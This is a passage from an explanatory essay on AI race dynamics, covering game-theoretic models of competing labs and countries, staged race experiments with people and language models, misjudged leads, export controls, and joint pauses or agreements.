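A fairly modest advantage from arriving first is enough to cause a dangerous race, because each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that speed adds. Doubling that advantage (*κ*) makes little further difference, because the companies are already putting as much computing power into research as the model allows.

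The table shows the effect of steepness under Gan's bleak assumptions. The 75% figure comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose *κ* to make the companies put half of their computing power into research, so we can't use the model to estimate how steep the real contest is. When he lowers the risk of racing to 25%, a common speed still reduces it to about 4%.

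A country's leaders might care about much more than a commercial prize. If they expected a six-month lead to decide a war, their *κ* would be far higher than 0.075. But a government would also count the harm to its own population, most of which a company can ignore.

### People and language models in staged races

Researchers have begun to test whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each played one of two companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

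The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The experiment grew out of an older theoretical model. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the final prize is much larger than the rewards along the way, there is a range of risks in which unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off playing safe. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, that range runs from 33% to 78%. At lower risks the extra speed is worth it, while players should learn to be safe once the risk exceeds 78%.

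People responded much less to the risk than that. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. In a typical nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7 each.

The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In a simple version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices in the race.

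The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. But this result only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared in an analysis that left out players' first choices. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern weakened or reversed. On average across all situations, players who were behind were not clearly more likely to choose Unsafe.

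Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test the effects of risk and of players' attitudes to it. They found no difference between the two higher levels of risk and no effect of attitudes, and only then looked at who was ahead. They acknowledge that these later analyses were exploratory. Someone needs to repeat the experiment with the question about falling behind planned from the start.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and collected 60 sets of decisions from each. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. People averaged 56%.

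They also ran races with three to five players and recorded how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe from each position:

| Model and instructions | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality given | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, told to be risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality given | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but when instructed to like risk, it took more when it was ahead. This reversal doesn't show that leading made it reckless, because unsafe choices move a player forward faster, and so the players who take the most risks tend to end up in the lead. The same problem affects the experiment with people, where it could hide a real effect of falling behind.

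It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A government that asked a language model for advice on an arms race might therefore get an answer that depended more on the model and the wording of the question than on the situation.

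In both experiments, only the winner faced any risk. Players could also see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which real governments can't. The experiments are reasonable evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but poor evidence about how much risk a government would take with its own population.

### When leaders misjudge how much a lead matters

All these incentives depend on what leaders believe about steepness, whether or not they are right. In the earlier example of two countries competing for a prize worth 100, if the true *m* is 1 but both believe it is 2, each spends 50 instead of 25. They still have equal chances of winning, so they could not tell from the result that they were wrong, and each might even conclude that its spending had saved it.

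If only A makes this mistake, and each country adjusts to the other's budget, A spends about 39 and B about 23. This original calculation shows what happens if A is wrong, and what happens if A is right and B has underestimated *m*:

| True value of *m* | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A is wrong) | 62% | 23 | 14 |
| 2 (B is wrong) | 73% | 34 | 3 |

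When A exaggerates, it loses only about 2 of the 25 points it would otherwise have expected, while B loses 11. A also wins more often than before. Its leaders would have little reason to question their belief, even though it had made both countries worse off. But if the contest really is steep, B's scepticism leads it to spend too little, and it wins only 27% of the time.

Overestimating *m* is more dangerous when the choice is whether to attack. If A believes *m* is 10 when it is 1, it expects to lose 36 points instead of 5 from B's 20% gain, and may start a war to avoid a small loss. The more aggressive advice in RAND's exercises came from a similar belief.

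Governments can also misjudge the gap itself. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces displayed drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets. The Indian Express reports that Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and urged companies to speed up. The defence company Anduril then began producing similar drones in Ohio three months ahead of schedule, partly to close the gap. But a parade can't show how well a drone's software works or how many drones could survive a war.

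The Americans may have been right to respond, since waiting for proof could take years. But China can see the new factory just as the Americans saw the parade. The same report describes American, Chinese and Russian agents watching one another's production lines, displays and arms deals. If each side assumes the worst about what it can't see and believes a small lead would be decisive, both will keep spending even if neither has a useful advantage.

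### Preserving a lead or slowing down together

Many American policymakers want to preserve the country's lead by controlling chip exports and having the military adopt AI faster. Supporters often argue that it would be reckless for the United States to stop alone. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, which warned that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

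Export controls and faster adoption depend on different estimates of sensitivity. Export controls mainly affect the gap between models, while adoption affects the gap between fielded forces. Suppose, as before, that a 1% improvement in models makes a force 0.3% stronger. These are the gains in the chance of winning for a country that starts level, before its rival responds:

| *m* | Gain from models that are 10% better | Gain from a fielded force that is 10% stronger |
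|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 3.6 points | 11.7 points |
| 20 | 13.9 points | 37.1 points |

Faster adoption can therefore be worthwhile even if *m*, the steepness of the contest, is much lower. The case for export controls requires a high *m*, a strong link between model capability and military strength, or a capability gap much larger than 10%. A gap that large is possible, since a lead of several months already amounts to a two- or threefold difference on some measures of AI capability. The link between capability and strength is probably much stronger for cyber operations, where a better model can be in use within weeks, than for a whole army.

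A lead could also give the leader time to work on safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead can make the leader willing to pause, though the follower may keep racing. This is a good argument for a lead only if the leader uses it to slow down. A government that tried to keep its lead as large as possible would not take any precautions that slowed it down.

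Controls can also provoke the rival. If Chinese leaders thought a small gap in AI would decide a war, they would have a stronger reason to sabotage American projects or attack Taiwan before the gap grew. Trying to preserve a lead is therefore safest when the lead is valuable but the rival doesn't consider it decisive, and a government can't count on both conditions being true.

Rivals could instead slow down together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports developing it. Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause can serve each country's own interests if losing control of AI would be bad enough. Each side would have to believe that the other will keep to the agreement, but neither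 would have to trust the other's values.

Gan's results suggest that voluntary restraint by one company would achieve far less than a common rule. If one of the three companies in his model slows to the best common speed, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for audits and safety controls, but it doesn't limit speed or cover Chinese companies. Without a speed limit, the companies in his model would keep racing.

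He finds that complete openness would slow the race as well. If every company immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and none would gain by hurrying. But foreign rivals could read the same findings. A government that considers its lead over those rivals decisive would not allow such publication, while one that thinks a few months make no difference might accept it in return for a safer industry at home.

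An agreement between countries would save them more money and risk in a steep contest, but it would also be harder to keep. At *m* = 1, a secret 10% edge would hardly matter, so inspectors could miss some cheating without much harm. At *m* = 20, even a 2% edge would raise a country's chance of winning to 60%, and no inspector could reliably detect a difference that small. Countries that believed the contest was this steep would probably need to limit something easy to count, such as large data centres, and set the limit low enough that hiding a few wouldn't help.
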